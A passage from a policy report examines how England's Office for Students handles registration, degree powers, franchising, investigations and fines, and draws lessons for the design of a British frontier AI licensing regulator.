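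Johnson told the Lords committee that the OfS had "ignored" its duties on competition and choice. Apart from bureaucracy, Johnson's main complaint was about validation. A new college that cannot award degrees usually has to rely on a possible competitor to validate its courses. Alex Proudfoot, who led the association of independent providers, said that a college generally had to know someone to find a validator, and that it was hard to see what the process would cost.

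The number of registered providers has disappointed the Act's supporters. The government had forecast 606 by 2023–24, but Behan counted 424. The OfS registered 390 providers in its first two years, most of which were operating before the OfS existed, and only 36 between 2021 and 2024. Behan called this a "largely static market".

The OfS may not deserve all the blame. Nicola Dandridge, its first chief executive, told the Lords that starting a university is very difficult and that the original hopes were perhaps too optimistic. Ministers also changed their minds, and by December 2022 the Department for Education was saying that it no longer had a policy of actively seeking more providers. The OfS still had a duty to have regard to competition, although the department no longer pursued one of the main purposes for which it had wanted that duty.

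#### The student interest

The OfS has struggled to define students' interests, which makes it hard to use them to settle such conflicts. Some students want cheap courses near home, others want a famous university, and current students may want more money spent on teaching even when their university needs it to stay solvent.

Paul Ashwin, a professor of higher education, told the Lords committee that the OfS had published no significant work on what students' interests were, and that this left the government free to define them. Student representatives complained that the regulator spent time on free speech when students were more worried about the cost of living. The OfS replied that the cost of living was largely outside its remit, and that Parliament was about to give it a legal duty on free speech. The committee asked the OfS to define the student interest with students' help and publish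 the result.

The following year, Behan found that most students who spoke to the review had never heard of the OfS, and that the regulator still needed to explain how its work served them. Jim Dickinson was much harsher in *What does OfS think students are for?* (Wonkhe, December 2026), arguing that the regulator had come to treat a university's survival as a substitute for its students' interests. The OfS's latest update on university finances ran to 22 pages without discussing teaching quality or course closures. Dickinson acknowledged that separate OfS guidance tells providers to consult students about cuts and compensate them for broken promises.

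#### Behan's four priorities

Behan thought the OfS was trying to do too much. His review recommended that it concentrate on the quality of higher education, providers' financial sustainability, students' interests and the protection of public money. It did not list competition. Behan also argued that the future of higher education was too important to leave to an imperfect market.

These priorities would make the regulator's work clearer, but they would not change section 2. The OfS would still have to consider competition in every relevant decision, even as its reviewer encouraged it to concentrate on other things. An unranked list lets a regulator shift its focus without new legislation, but it also means the regulator can end up giving little attention to one of the main reasons it was created, without Parliament voting to remove that purpose.

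### The 2026 limits on growth

In June 2026 the OfS decided to stop poorly rated providers from expanding freely. It will rate providers through a new version of the Teaching Excellence Framework, a national scheme for judging teaching. Each provider with enough data will receive separate ratings of Gold, Silver, Bronze or Requires improvement for student experience and student outcomes. The first assessments will take place in 2027–28, starting with providers that already have a low rating.

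A provider with a Requires improvement rating in either area will face a limit on student numbers. A Bronze provider will too, although the OfS left open how automatic that limit would be. It planned to consult in autumn 2026 on this and on how the limits would work. Advance HE, which supports university leaders and governors, pointed out that the decision did not give the size of the limits. The limits could last at least three years, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS green-lights three-year student caps for TEF poor performers* (2026).

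A Bronze rating used to be a mark of good quality. McVitty explains in *First round of consultation on future TEF sees movement* that a Bronze provider had met an expected standard that was already high. Bronze will now mean that a provider meets only the minimum requirements, so the OfS could restrict a college that has broken no condition.

The Office for Students defended the limits by arguing that reputation alone had given providers only a limited incentive to improve. It said the limits would not reduce a provider's existing student numbers, and that they would encourage competition because providers would have to offer better courses to grow.

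Most respondents to the consultation opposed at least one of the proposed incentives or penalties. Some warned that a college could lose income, cut spending on teaching, and then find it even harder to earn a better rating. Others feared the effects on areas with few universities and on colleges that teach many disadvantaged students. University Alliance (2026), which represents a group of universities, claimed credit for concessions. For example, during the first cycle the OfS will not normally treat a Bronze rating as a sign that a provider may break its conditions.

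In Times Higher Education's *Revised TEF ‘unfairly penalises smaller institutions’* (2026), smaller institutions object that the new system relies too heavily on data. A few unhappy or unsuccessful students can change a small college's figures but hardly affect a large university's. The plans partly address this, since the OfS will not rate a provider on any aspect for which it lacks reliable data. IHE, which represents independent providers, also worries that a low or missing rating could delay a newer college's application for degree awarding powers.

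The limits on lower-rated colleges may help students if the ratings are accurate, because fewer will enrol at weak providers. But they may also help incumbents. Wonkhe reported that large research-intensive universities had expected their intake of British undergraduates to fall by 2.5% in 2026, but it rose by 4.3%. Every other group recruited fewer than it had forecast, and the market did not grow overall. Restricting lower-rated colleges could add to that shift.

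The government supports the limits and also plans a law to restrict the growth of some courses with poor earnings returns, according to the *Minister for Skills letter june 2026* (2026). The letter cites research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies that found no positive return for 25% of students. The law would put value for money ahead of choice, because a student may want a course even if it leads to low pay.

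### Would the same combination suit AI?

The comparison with AI is again our own. An AI regulator would face the same tension between competition and protection, but the stakes would be much higher on both sides.

Safety rules usually carry fixed costs. Suppose that testing, security and specialist staff cost every licensed developer £20 million a year. A company with £20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with £100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the rules because they would keep smaller rivals out. Higher education has a mild version of this problem. Small colleges told Behan's team that the OfS's registration fees were a disproportionate burden, since large universities pay less per student.

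An AI regulator could reduce these costs without lowering its standards. For example, AISI could run some of the expensive tests for small developers, and the regulator could demand less evidence for models with fewer dangerous abilities. The regulator should be more careful about exempting a company just because it is small, because a company with few customers could still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

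Competition can also weaken safety. A developer that delays a release to finish its tests may lose customers to one that does not, and customers may not object if the danger falls mainly on other people. A regulator with a duty to encourage competition might accept weak evidence of safety from a new company to give the incumbents a rival. A licence test for every developer would help, because a cautious company would no longer lose business to a competitor that skipped the tests.

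Still, a safety regulator has reasons to want several strong developers. If one company supplied most hospitals and government departments, officials would hesitate to suspend its licence, however badly it behaved. They would also have fewer independent experts to help them check its claims.

Developers may sometimes need to cooperate, too, by warning one another about an attack or agreeing to delay a dangerous type of model. The 2017 Act requires the OfS to consider the benefits of collaboration, but that wording does not exempt universities from competition law. The CMA could see an agreement between AI companies to hold back products as a cartel, even if they made it for safety reasons. An AI statute would need to state which agreements are lawful.

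Critics of the OfS mostly complain that it did too little for new providers, and its record does not show that it became reckless for the sake of competition. But governments hope for much larger economic gains from AI than from new colleges, so an AI regulator might face far stronger pressure to approve new products.

#### People who never bought the model

The OfS knows whom it has to protect, because students enrol, sign contracts, answer national surveys and complain. The Act requires at least one member of the OfS board to have experience of representing them.

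By contrast, when criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients have no contract for Trading Standards to examine and no refund to claim. Better information would not protect them either, because they did not choose the model. The methods that worked in the Irshad case would help a customer whom a developer had misled about what a chatbot can do, but not these patients.

An AI regulator could leave most ordinary consumer disputes to the CMA and Trading Standards. Its work should start with harm to the public, and the law governing it should define that harm more clearly than the OfS has defined the student interest. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, does this by setting thresholds for deaths, injuries and financial damage. A definition based only on catastrophes would miss smaller harms, but it would give officials and courts a test to apply.

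An AI regulator could also adapt the OfS's limits on growth. It could let a developer with a mediocre safety record keep its existing customers, but stop it from adding users or selling to hospitals until it improved. This would be less drastic than withdrawing a licence, and would work best for errors that do more damage as more people rely on a model. It would do little about a model that a single user could turn into a weapon. A three-year wait between assessments would also be far too long.

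### Three ways to arrange the duties

A new developer might apply for an AI licence with a model that costs half as much as its rivals' models, but whose tests leave serious doubt about whether it would help a beginner attack a power station. Whether the regulator grants the licence could depend on the regulator's duties.

Under a ranked duty with safety first, the regulator would refuse approval until the developer provided enough evidence to resolve the doubt, however low the price. Companies would know this before they applied, and MPs would have a clear standard by which to judge the regulator. The regulator could also resist a minister who wanted a quick approval for economic reasons. But officials could always find some remaining risk and might refuse almost everyone, since nobody would blame them for the benefits lost when a model was never released.

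With an unranked list like the OfS's, the regulator might grant a limited licence, perhaps for a small number of vetted customers. An unranked list suits a technology whose risks are uncertain and vary from model to model. Officials could put safety first for a model with dangerous abilities and competition first for a harmless one, without asking Parliament to change the law each time. But it would also let them approve the power station model because of its price, as long as they recorded that they had considered safety.

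If the decision were divided between two bodies, a safety regulator would judge the tests and the CMA would deal with mergers, cartels and dominant companies. Each would have a clear purpose and the right experts, and the public could see when they disagreed. The CMA's powers already cover the whole economy, so Parliament would not need to create a second competition authority for AI.

Dividing regulation between several bodies has caused problems in higher education. The Lords committee found that the number of regulators had led to duplication and red tape, and the Irshad case passed slowly between two organisations. Different functions also don't always need separate bodies. Behan found no operational conflict between the OfS's regulation and its distribution of government grants, because different staff did each job. But grants and regulation may be easier to combine than competition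 and safety, because a decision about one university's grant rarely requires the OfS to lower its standards.

A frontier AI regulator should probably have safety as its first duty and competition as its second, while the CMA keeps its existing powers. The regulator may be unable to undo the damage if it wrongly approves a dangerous model, but it can admit a wrongly refused developer a few months later. That delay may still be serious if the developer's model would have helped doctors or scientists.

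British banking has a similar arrangement. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a primary objective to keep them safe and sound and a secondary one to facilitate competition. An AI regulator with the same kind of secondary duty could not approve the power station model just because it was cheap. But if two testing methods gave equally good evidence, it would have to favour the one a small developer could afford.

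## Controlling entry: the register and its tests

A college can teach higher education in England without registering with the Office for Students (OfS). It can enrol students who pay their own fees, or teach on behalf of a registered university. Without registration, though, it gives up public money and the right to apply for its own degree awarding powers. The 2022 edition of the OfS's framework sets out what each category of registration offers.

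| Benefit | Approved (fee cap) | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching grants from the OfS | Yes | No |
| Research grants through Research England | Yes | No |
| Loans for students on eligible courses | Yes, up to the higher fee limit if the provider has an access plan | Yes, up to a lower amount, though the provider may charge more |
| Right to apply to sponsor international students | Yes | Yes |
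| Right to apply for degree awarding powers | Yes | Yes |
| Right to apply to use "university" in its name | Yes | Yes |

For many colleges, access to student loans is reason enough to register. In 2019 the OfS refused to register the Bloomsbury Institute, a private college that taught business, law and accountancy. Without registration, the college could have recruited new British students only if they could fund themselves, and it might not have survived, according to Kingsley Napley's *Office for Students refusal to register higher education provider unlawful* (2020).

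### What an applicant has to show

The OfS first checks that the applicant is the right kind of organisation. More than half of its higher education activity must take place in England, counted by where staff design and deliver the courses rather than where the students are. The applicant normally needs its own name, students, governing body and accounts, and another registered provider must not control it. These rules make it harder for an owner to split a business to avoid regulation.

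A company incorporated abroad can register. If its ownership is hard to trace, the OfS can bring in outside investigators, charge the applicant for their work, and stop considering the application if the applicant does not pay.

The applicant must then satisfy the initial conditions, which cover quality, academic standards, students' results, finances, management and fair treatment of students. The OfS calls them "baseline requirements" and mostly describes the results it wants, leaving the methods to the provider. It tightened two parts of the test in August 2025 (Office for Students, *OfS announces reforms to its registration tests*, 2025). Condition C5 requires clear information about what happens if a course changes, and fair processes for refunds, compensation and complaints. Conditions E7, E8 and E9 cover governance and require, among other things, staff who understand the OfS's rules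 and a system for catching fraud.

The applicant sends evidence on each condition, and the OfS can ask for more or use what it already knows. The OfS also assesses the risk that the applicant will later break each ongoing condition, based on how likely a breach is and how much harm it would do. If a college passes every initial test but still looks fragile, perhaps because it depends on one course, the OfS can register it and attach a specific condition. An overseas company, for example, might have to keep enough money in the United Kingdom or accept the jurisdiction of the English courts.

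If the OfS intends to refuse an application, it must give its reasons and allow at least 28 days for a reply before its final decision. Rejected applicants could once reapply as soon as they had fixed the problem, but those that applied on or after 1 January 2026 must wait 12 months before reapplying. The OfS hopes this will discourage half-finished applications, but the wait also makes a mistaken refusal more damaging.

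### Degree awarding powers before a track record

A provider that has taught higher education for three years can apply for degree awarding powers (DAPs) based on its record. A newer provider can use a route called "New DAPs", which lets it award its own degrees during a three-year probation. The OfS carries out a final assessment before granting full powers.

With this route, a new college doesn't have to persuade a competitor to validate its courses. But it has few or no graduates whose results the OfS could examine, so the OfS has to rely on the college's plans, staff and academic rules. The first students bear part of the risk that the plans fail.

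Colleges complain mainly about how long the process takes. The OfS expects an assessment for New Degree Awarding Powers to last about 20 to 26 weeks. The Academy of Live Technology in West Yorkshire applied in November 2023 and waited nine months for the OfS to start its review. Times Higher Education's *Colleges in limbo amid ‘two-year wait’ for degree-awarding powers* (2025) reports that, two years after applying, the academy expected the OfS to look at its final documents in March 2026. The head of another institution, close to the end of its probation, said the OfS had asked to postpone the final assessment. That institution had planned its investments around the OfS's timetable.

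### The Bloomsbury case

The OfS refused Bloomsbury's application because too few of its students continued from first to second year, and too few went on to professional jobs or postgraduate study. Most of the students were mature, and many came from disadvantaged backgrounds. The published condition required a provider to secure "successful outcomes for all its students". An unpublished staff document contained the numbers that decided what this meant, and Wonkhe described how assessors used them:

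1. They compared the college's results with fixed baselines. If 75% or fewer of its full-time first-degree students continued into the second year, for example, the result was "of significant concern".
2. They divided students into groups by characteristics such as age and ethnicity, and looked for groups with poor results. If more than 75% of the college's students belonged to such groups, the OfS presumed that the college had failed the condition.
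3. They considered the college's context, such as its size and the type of courses it taught.

Under the second step, a college of 1,000 students was presumed to have failed if, for example, 800 of them belonged to groups with poor results. This could have odd effects, because a student who was doing well still counted against the college if too many others in the same group had dropped out.

Bloomsbury lost in the High Court in March 2020, but the Court of Appeal quashed the refusal in July and gave its reasons in August, in *Bloomsbury Institute Limited v The Office for Students* (Bean, Males and Simler, 2020).

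The OfS's director of competition and registration had set the policy on how much allowance to make for disadvantaged students, but the OfS's own rules reserved that decision for its board. The board could have delegated the decision but had not, and it never considered the policy document.

The OfS had also neither published nor consulted on its policy of making no special allowance for courses that begin with a foundation year, which mattered a great deal to Bloomsbury. The OfS replied that the college had been able to respond to the provisional refusal. The judges thought that was too late, because by then the college was arguing against a policy that the OfS had already settled.

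The judges did not decide whether the thresholds were irrational, although Lord Justice Bean found the OfS's explanation of the second step "very hard to follow". They also did not order the OfS to register Bloomsbury. The regulator had to reconsider the application and repay £144,500 in costs, according to Times Higher Education's *Court quashes OfS’ refusal to register for-profit college* (2020). The OfS had refused eleven providers over weak student outcomes by that summer, so the flaw potentially affected more than one college. The OfS could have avoided it fairly easily by consulting on the thresholds and asking its board to approve them.

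### Nine months with the register closed

On 2 December 2024 the OfS stopped accepting applications for registration, degree awarding powers and university title, the first time it had closed the register. Chowen's *OfS closes HE register and puts new degree powers on ice* reports that 18 applications for registration and 20 for degree awarding powers were paused. Applications at a more advanced stage continued.

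The OfS wanted its staff to concentrate on universities in financial trouble. Its forecasts suggested that up to 72% of providers could be in deficit in 2025–26 unless they took significant action, and that the sector's income could fall £3.4 billion short of what providers expected. Parallel Parliament's *Office for Students* (2025) records a minister giving these figures in the House of Lords while defending the closure, which the minister admitted was not ideal. Philippa Pickford, the OfS's director of regulation, said that risks to students already in the system had to come before the benefits of new institutions.

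That is a reasonable order of priorities in an emergency, but the Act does not clearly allow it. The OfS must register any applicant that meets the conditions and applies in the manner the OfS has specified. It closed the register by specifying a manner that ruled out applications before August 2025. The lawyer Smita Jamdar called this legally questionable, because a regulator that could do it for ten months could do it indefinitely, which would make the duty to register meaningless. Chowen reported in *Dismay and delay as OfS wrecks higher ed plans* that IHE, the independent providers' association, was taking advice on a court challenge.

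Waltham Forest College, one of the applicants, had already hired specialist staff, bought equipment and refurbished rooms for health courses it had planned with local NHS trusts. HIT Training, another applicant, had persuaded employers to commit 350 places to a hospitality degree programme. Its managing director complained that the OfS was helping failing providers at the expense of financially stable ones. The Academy of Contemporary Music later said the delay would cost it an extra year of validation fees.

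The OfS reopened registration on 28 August 2025 and dealt with the paused applications first. By December, according to IHE's chief executive, Alex Proudfoot, some new applicants had heard that they would wait "the best part of a year" before anyone looked at their applications. They also faced new conditions on fairness and governance, which did not apply to universities already on the register. Wonkhe mocked this arrangement. A bad refund policy does a student the same harm at an old university as at a new college, though there is a case for asking more of an organisation with no track record.

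### Teaching without registering

Franchising lets companies teach publicly funded students without joining the register. The registered university enrols the students and receives their fees, and the company teaches them in return for a share. The university remains responsible for the quality of the course. The OfS regulates the university and normally has no direct relationship with the company.

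Oxford Business College had about 5,000 students in April 2025 and taught courses for five registered institutions. Whistleblowers had alleged that many of its students did not attend or could not speak adequate English. The Student Loans Company found that 656 applications had come from a single internet address. Government auditors then sampled 200 students and reported that 134 had missed more than 60% of their classes. The college disputed the auditors' figures, and a partner university questioned the attendance thresholds. The auditors made no finding of fraud.

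The education secretary, not the OfS, decided to make Oxford Business College's courses ineligible for student loans. About 4,700 students left or transferred. In August 2025 the judge quashed the decision because the process had been unfair (Ellenbogen, 2025, *Oxford Business College UK Limited v The Secretary of State for Education*). The college had not seen the auditors' full reports or learned what standard it had to meet, and it had about two weeks to answer. The auditors had recommended tighter checks, not an end to the funding, but officials did not point this out to the education secretary. The judge did not decide whether the college had taught its courses properly.

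During the hearing, the government's lawyer said that a university could agree a new franchise with the college the next day without prior approval, and that the course would automatically qualify for loans. The minister could only withdraw the funding afterwards.

Requiring companies with 300 or more franchised students to register will close part of this gap. These companies had to apply by 1 July 2026, and those that did will keep their funding until the OfS decides on their applications. An unregistered company that later grows past the threshold will lose loans for new students for a year, according to the Office for Students' *Subcontracting or validating higher education*.

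An owner could still stay below the limit by running two companies with 290 students each, unless the rule counted companies under common ownership together. FE Week reported that four in ten organisations the government consulted feared that companies would stay just below the limit. The new rule has also lengthened the queue for registration. In September 2026 the OfS warned other applicants in *Regulatory advice 3* (2025) that the rush of franchise applications was likely to delay some of theirs.

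A further proposal would regulate the agreements themselves. Universities would need the OfS's approval before signing a "high-risk" franchise, and would have to show that the course met an educational need, according to Times Higher Education's *Hand OfS powers to block risky franchise deals, report says* (2026). The approval would come with enforceable limits. Ministers have separately promised a law to let the OfS act faster on franchising. Dickinson's *Franchised HE is getting bigger, owners are getting richer* (2026) used new OfS data and found that the problem companies had grown over the past year, made more profit and lost more students.

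### What an AI licence would cover

The OfS registers an organisation and then decides separately whether it may award degrees. An AI regulator would have more options for what to license, and each would leave a different gap. The comparison with the OfS is our own.

| What needs a licence | What the regulator would judge | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its managers, security, finances and safety record | A well-run company can still train a dangerous model |
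| The training run | The plan, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do | A more efficient method may need too little computing power to count |
| The model | Test results | Staff may already be using the model internally |
| The release | Safeguards, and who will have access | Theft, or an accident before release |
| The computing cluster | The owner's security and checks on customers | Clusters abroad |

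ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would combine several of these. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences and would turn AISI into the regulator that issues them.

The training licence would apply to models that need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, which is also the threshold for notification in the EU. The developer would have to present a plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down. A compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone who wanted to build an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application did not make the model significantly more capable.

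The first two thresholds are only loosely matched. A cluster performing exactly 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. One ten times as fast would need about 116 days. The compute licence would therefore cover many data centres too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. That breadth would make it harder to hide a large run by dividing it among several sites, but the regulator would have to supervise many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

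The application licence deals with a problem much like franchising. A licensed developer might sell access to a company that removes the model's safeguards or connects it to dangerous tools. If only the developer needed a licence, that company would be relying on someone else's approval, as Oxford Business College did. Automatic approval would spare ordinary software firms a long wait, but somebody has to decide whether an application has made a model significantly more capable. If the firms decide for themselves, the regulator will need to check a sample of their decisions.

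ControlAI also wants to prohibit certain capabilities, whatever a model's size. One proposed rule would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. That would affect everyday work at any laboratory where a model writes training code, so it is much more than an entry test.

A company licence with separate approval for the riskiest steps would probably work better than any single licence. The regulator would assess a developer's managers and security once, keep that assessment up to date, and examine each training run or release above a set level of risk. Checks on data centres would mainly help the regulator find developers that had not applied for a licence.

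The regulator could adapt New DAPs to admit a developer with no record. It could grant a probationary licence to serve a limited number of vetted customers, and widen it if the developer handled early problems well. It could not offer the same terms to a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights, because it could not withdraw the copies if the developer failed its probation.

### Release control without a statute

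*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how the United States held back models last summer without passing a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, which published it, is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of the administration.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order on AI includes a statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing |
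| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ends public access to them |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but does not publish it |

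OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. That is why the Center calls the framework voluntary in name only. The OfS puts similar pressure on colleges, because registration is optional but very expensive to refuse.

The Center accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy, and to the president's freedom to favour one company over another. It wants Congress to require disclosure, allow developers to go to court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule a restriction.

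OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported approval, much less time than the OfS takes to assess a small college. A secret process can be fast because officials do not have to consult anyone or defend their reasons. But Bloomsbury could find out which numbers had led the OfS to reject its application and persuade a court that the OfS had adopted them unlawfully. An American developer cannot bring that kind of challenge against a framework it has not seen.

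A British AI regulator would have to publish its pass mark, but not every test. It could state, for example, how much help a model may give a beginner who is trying to make a pathogen, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. If it refused an application, it should show the developer enough of the results for the developer to challenge them. Some evidence may be too dangerous or sensitive to disclose in full, so the law would need a procedure for an independent expert to examine it on the developer's behalf.

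### Leverage over foreign developers

In place of student loans, an AI regulator in Britain would need something else that developers want, and three candidates stand out.

**Market access.** Parliament could make it unlawful to supply an unlicensed model to customers in Britain. This ban would have the widest effect, and the regulator could enforce it against both the developer and British businesses that buy the model. Individuals might still use a foreign service online.

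Ministers could refuse to buy unlicensed models for hospitals, schools and government departments. This would be the closest match to the rule that limits student loans to students at registered providers, because a developer could stay unlicensed and lose only public money. A company that earned most of its income elsewhere might accept that loss and keep selling its model to everyone else.

Licensing data centres would let the regulator deny British computing power to unlicensed developers, but it would not affect models trained abroad.

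Parliament would have to base the duty to hold an AI licence on where a developer's customers are. An applicant to the OfS register must carry out most of its higher education work in England, and an American developer would fail the equivalent test. The OfS's specific conditions for overseas companies would be easier to copy than this eligibility rule. The regulator could require a foreign developer to accept the jurisdiction of the English courts, keep enough money in Britain to pay fines, and appoint someone there with authority to withdraw a model.

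#### Jonathan Reynolds's objection

The British government doubts that it has enough leverage. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI because Britain might pass one and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said no single country could pass such a law alone. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

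The MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had recently said that testing before release should become the norm, though that need not mean a British law.

Reynolds's warning is most persuasive if the law would delay every release. A developer earning £500 million a year in Britain would have little reason to leave over a licence that cost it £20 million. But if each approval took six months, it might launch elsewhere first and let British customers wait. Britain would then get new models late, which is a smaller loss than the one Reynolds described but still serious. AISI recently found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test, in five hours according to Constantin. People who defend British networks need to study such systems before criminals use them.

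The claim that no country can act alone is weaker. California has passed a disclosure law by itself, and the EU can restrict a model across its market. Neither case settles the matter for Britain, since California is home to many of the companies and the EU has far more customers. But they suggest that whether Britain could act alone depends on what its law demands. A British regulator could accept test results that a developer had already produced for the EU or the United States, and ask for more only where those results left an important gap.

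Avoiding legislation would not guarantee access either. Britain had no frontier AI law in June, when American export controls took two leading models out of public use, presumably in Britain as well. Ministers have to weigh the risk that developers will withhold models because of a British law against the risk that the American government will cut off access whatever Britain does.

The fear about AISI deserves more weight, because its early access depends on developers' goodwill. The objection applies most strongly to ControlAI's plan, which would make AISI the licensing authority. A separate regulator, which Byrne's committee wants, would reduce the danger, provided the law let AISI keep some of what it learns from developers confidential. Parliament could also make early access for AISI a condition of the licence, but this would not bind a developer that had decided to avoid Britain.

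### A closed queue for AI

An AI regulator might one day stop taking new applications, as the OfS did in 2024. A serious incident at a licensed developer could occupy the regulator's best staff for months, and pausing applications would be the easiest way to free them.

A new developer with £120 million in the bank that spends £10 million a month on staff and computing power has enough money for a year. If the regulator stops taking applications for nine months, the company will have three months' money left when applications reopen, and probably a model that rivals have overtaken. Meanwhile, the incumbents will keep selling and sign long contracts with customers who might have waited for the newcomer. Some investors would stop funding challengers even after applications reopened.

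If every major new model needed its own approval, a closure would hold up incumbents too, and they would have a strong interest in getting the regulator working again. The OfS faced little pressure of this kind because registered universities could carry on as before. But an AI regulator would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, or the closure would leave known faults in models that people were already using.

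A regulator can also fall behind on applications while still accepting them, as the OfS did when the franchise applications arrived. If an AI law required thousands of small software firms to hold application licences, their submissions could crowd out those from the few frontier developers, which most need expert attention. Large developers might add to the problem by submitting many minor variants of a model. Separate teams for the two groups and higher fees for repeated applications would help.

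Parliament could set a deadline for decisions, perhaps 90 days from a complete application. If the regulator misses the deadline, a frontier model should not go on sale automatically, because a delay caused by a shortage of staff is not evidence that the model is safe. The developer could instead get its fee back and ask a court to order a decision. An existing, lower-risk service could continue in the meantime, much as franchised colleges keep their funding while the OfS considers their applications. If the regulator needed to stop accepting applications in an emergency, the law should require a vote in Parliament and a fixed end date, so that officials could not do it by changing the instructions for applicants.

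## Monitoring, investigation and fines

A provider may stay on the register for decades after passing the entry tests, so most of the OfS's work concerns providers it has already admitted. Officials collect data from them, follow up on warnings, and decide what to do when one appears to have broken a condition.

### How the OfS learns of a problem

The OfS gets most of its information from providers. Under section 8 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, every provider must supply whatever information the OfS requires for its work. Each year, universities send data on their students to Jisc, which collects it for the whole sector. They send accounts and financial forecasts to the OfS within five months of the end of their financial year.

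By the time those accounts arrive, some of the events in them are 17 months old. Providers therefore have to report certain events as they happen. The OfS's framework defines a reportable event as anything that materially affects, or could materially affect, a provider's legal form, its business model, or its ability or willingness to meet its conditions. Examples include a change of owner, a suspected fraud or a serious shortage of cash. The provider normally has five working days to report such an event.

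A definition this broad is hard to evade, because a provider cannot argue that its problem was missing from a list. But it leaves managers unsure what to report, and self-reporting depends on providers being willing to incriminate themselves. The OfS can partly make up for this with complaints from students and staff and warnings from bodies such as the Student Loans Company, which spotted the suspicious applications to Oxford Business College.

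The OfS uses this information to decide which providers to watch most closely. Section 7 of the Act ties each provider's conditions to its "regulatory risk", which covers only the risk that the provider will fail to comply with regulation by the OfS.

### Conditions, fines and suspension

The OfS has three main formal powers over a provider that it wants to keep on the register.

| Power | When the OfS can use it | Notice | Where the provider can challenge it |
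|---|---|---|---|
| Specific condition | At any time, even without a breach | Reasons and at least 28 days to reply, unless the OfS imposes it at registration | High Court, by judicial review |
| Fine | After an apparent breach, past or present | Reasons and at least 28 days to reply | First-tier Tribunal |
| Suspension | After an apparent breach, past or present | The same, unless public money needs urgent protection | High Court, by judicial review |

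In a judicial review, the court decides whether the regulator acted lawfully, and it often lets a lawful decision stand even if it would have decided differently. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the decisions of many public bodies, can also consider whether the OfS got its facts wrong and whether the amount of a fine is reasonable.

The OfS might use a specific condition to require a college that is short of money to send in monthly cash figures, or to stop it from recruiting to a weak course. This is probably the most useful of the three powers, because the OfS can act on a risk before anyone has broken a rule and relax the condition once the risk has passed.

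Suspension can be partial, and the OfS must specify the purposes for which it will treat the provider as unregistered. It can also list steps that will end the suspension. The Act's sections on *Enforcement of ongoing registration conditions* also make an earlier fine or suspension a possible ground for removing a provider later.

The Act gives all three powers to "the OfS" without saying who inside it should use them. The board delegates most decisions to the chief executive, other staff or committees. In the Bloomsbury case, an official took a decision that the board had kept for itself. The Sussex case later exposed a different weakness in how the OfS makes decisions.

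### The maximum fine

The government's 2019 Regulations on monetary penalties in higher education cap a fine at 2% of a provider's qualifying income or £500,000, whichever is higher. Qualifying income means fees for higher education courses in England plus OfS grants, usually for the last financial year before the OfS gives notice of the fine. It excludes research grants and rent from student housing, so a university's total income may be much larger.

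| Qualifying income | 2% of it | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of qualifying income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £100,000 | £500,000 | 10% |
| £25 million | £500,000 | £500,000 | 2% |
| £300 million | £6 million | £6 million | 2% |

A small college therefore faces a proportionately larger maximum fine than a big university. The OfS can fine far less than the maximum, and the Regulations require it to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, the provider's record, and the effect of a fine on students. It generally bases the amount on qualifying income, according to FE News' *OfS sets out approach to calculating monetary penalties*.

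The OfS must also consider how much the provider gained from the breach, but the fine cannot exceed the cap, even to recover that gain. If a university with £300 million of qualifying income made £8 million by breaking a condition, the largest possible fine, £6 million, would still leave it £2 million better off.

### How long an investigation takes

In May 2022 the OfS announced that it was investigating business and management courses at eight universities and colleges. It sent academic experts to visit them and published the first two reports in September 2023. The experts had no concerns about London South Bank University. They raised concerns about staffing and support for students at the University of Bolton, and the OfS then had to decide whether Bolton had broken a condition.

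That is a long time for a student on a three-year course. Someone who enrolled at Bolton in September 2021 would have been starting the final year when the report came out.

### The University of Sussex case

The OfS investigated the University of Sussex for far longer, from 22 October 2021 to 27 March 2025. It opened the investigation after student protests against Kathleen Stock, a philosophy professor with gender-critical views. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026) summarises the 41-month investigation and explains why the High Court overturned the result.

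The investigation was about the university's documents rather than the protests. Sussex had a policy statement on trans and non-binary equality, based on a template from Advance HE that about ten other universities also used. The 2018 version required course materials to represent trans people positively, and staff could face discipline over "transphobic propaganda". The OfS decided that Sussex had broken two conditions:

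- **E1**, because three versions of the statement failed to uphold free speech and academic freedom.
- **E2(i)**, because the wrong people within the university had approved several documents, including two versions of the statement.

It fined the university £585,000. Sussex applied for judicial review in May 2025, and on 29 April 2026 Mrs Justice Lieven quashed the decision.

#### Why the OfS lost

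The OfS had no power to make its finding on condition E1. The Act lets it set conditions about a provider's "governing documents". The judge held that these are documents with some governing effect, and that Sussex's statement only set out a policy. The OfS's wider reading would have been unworkable.

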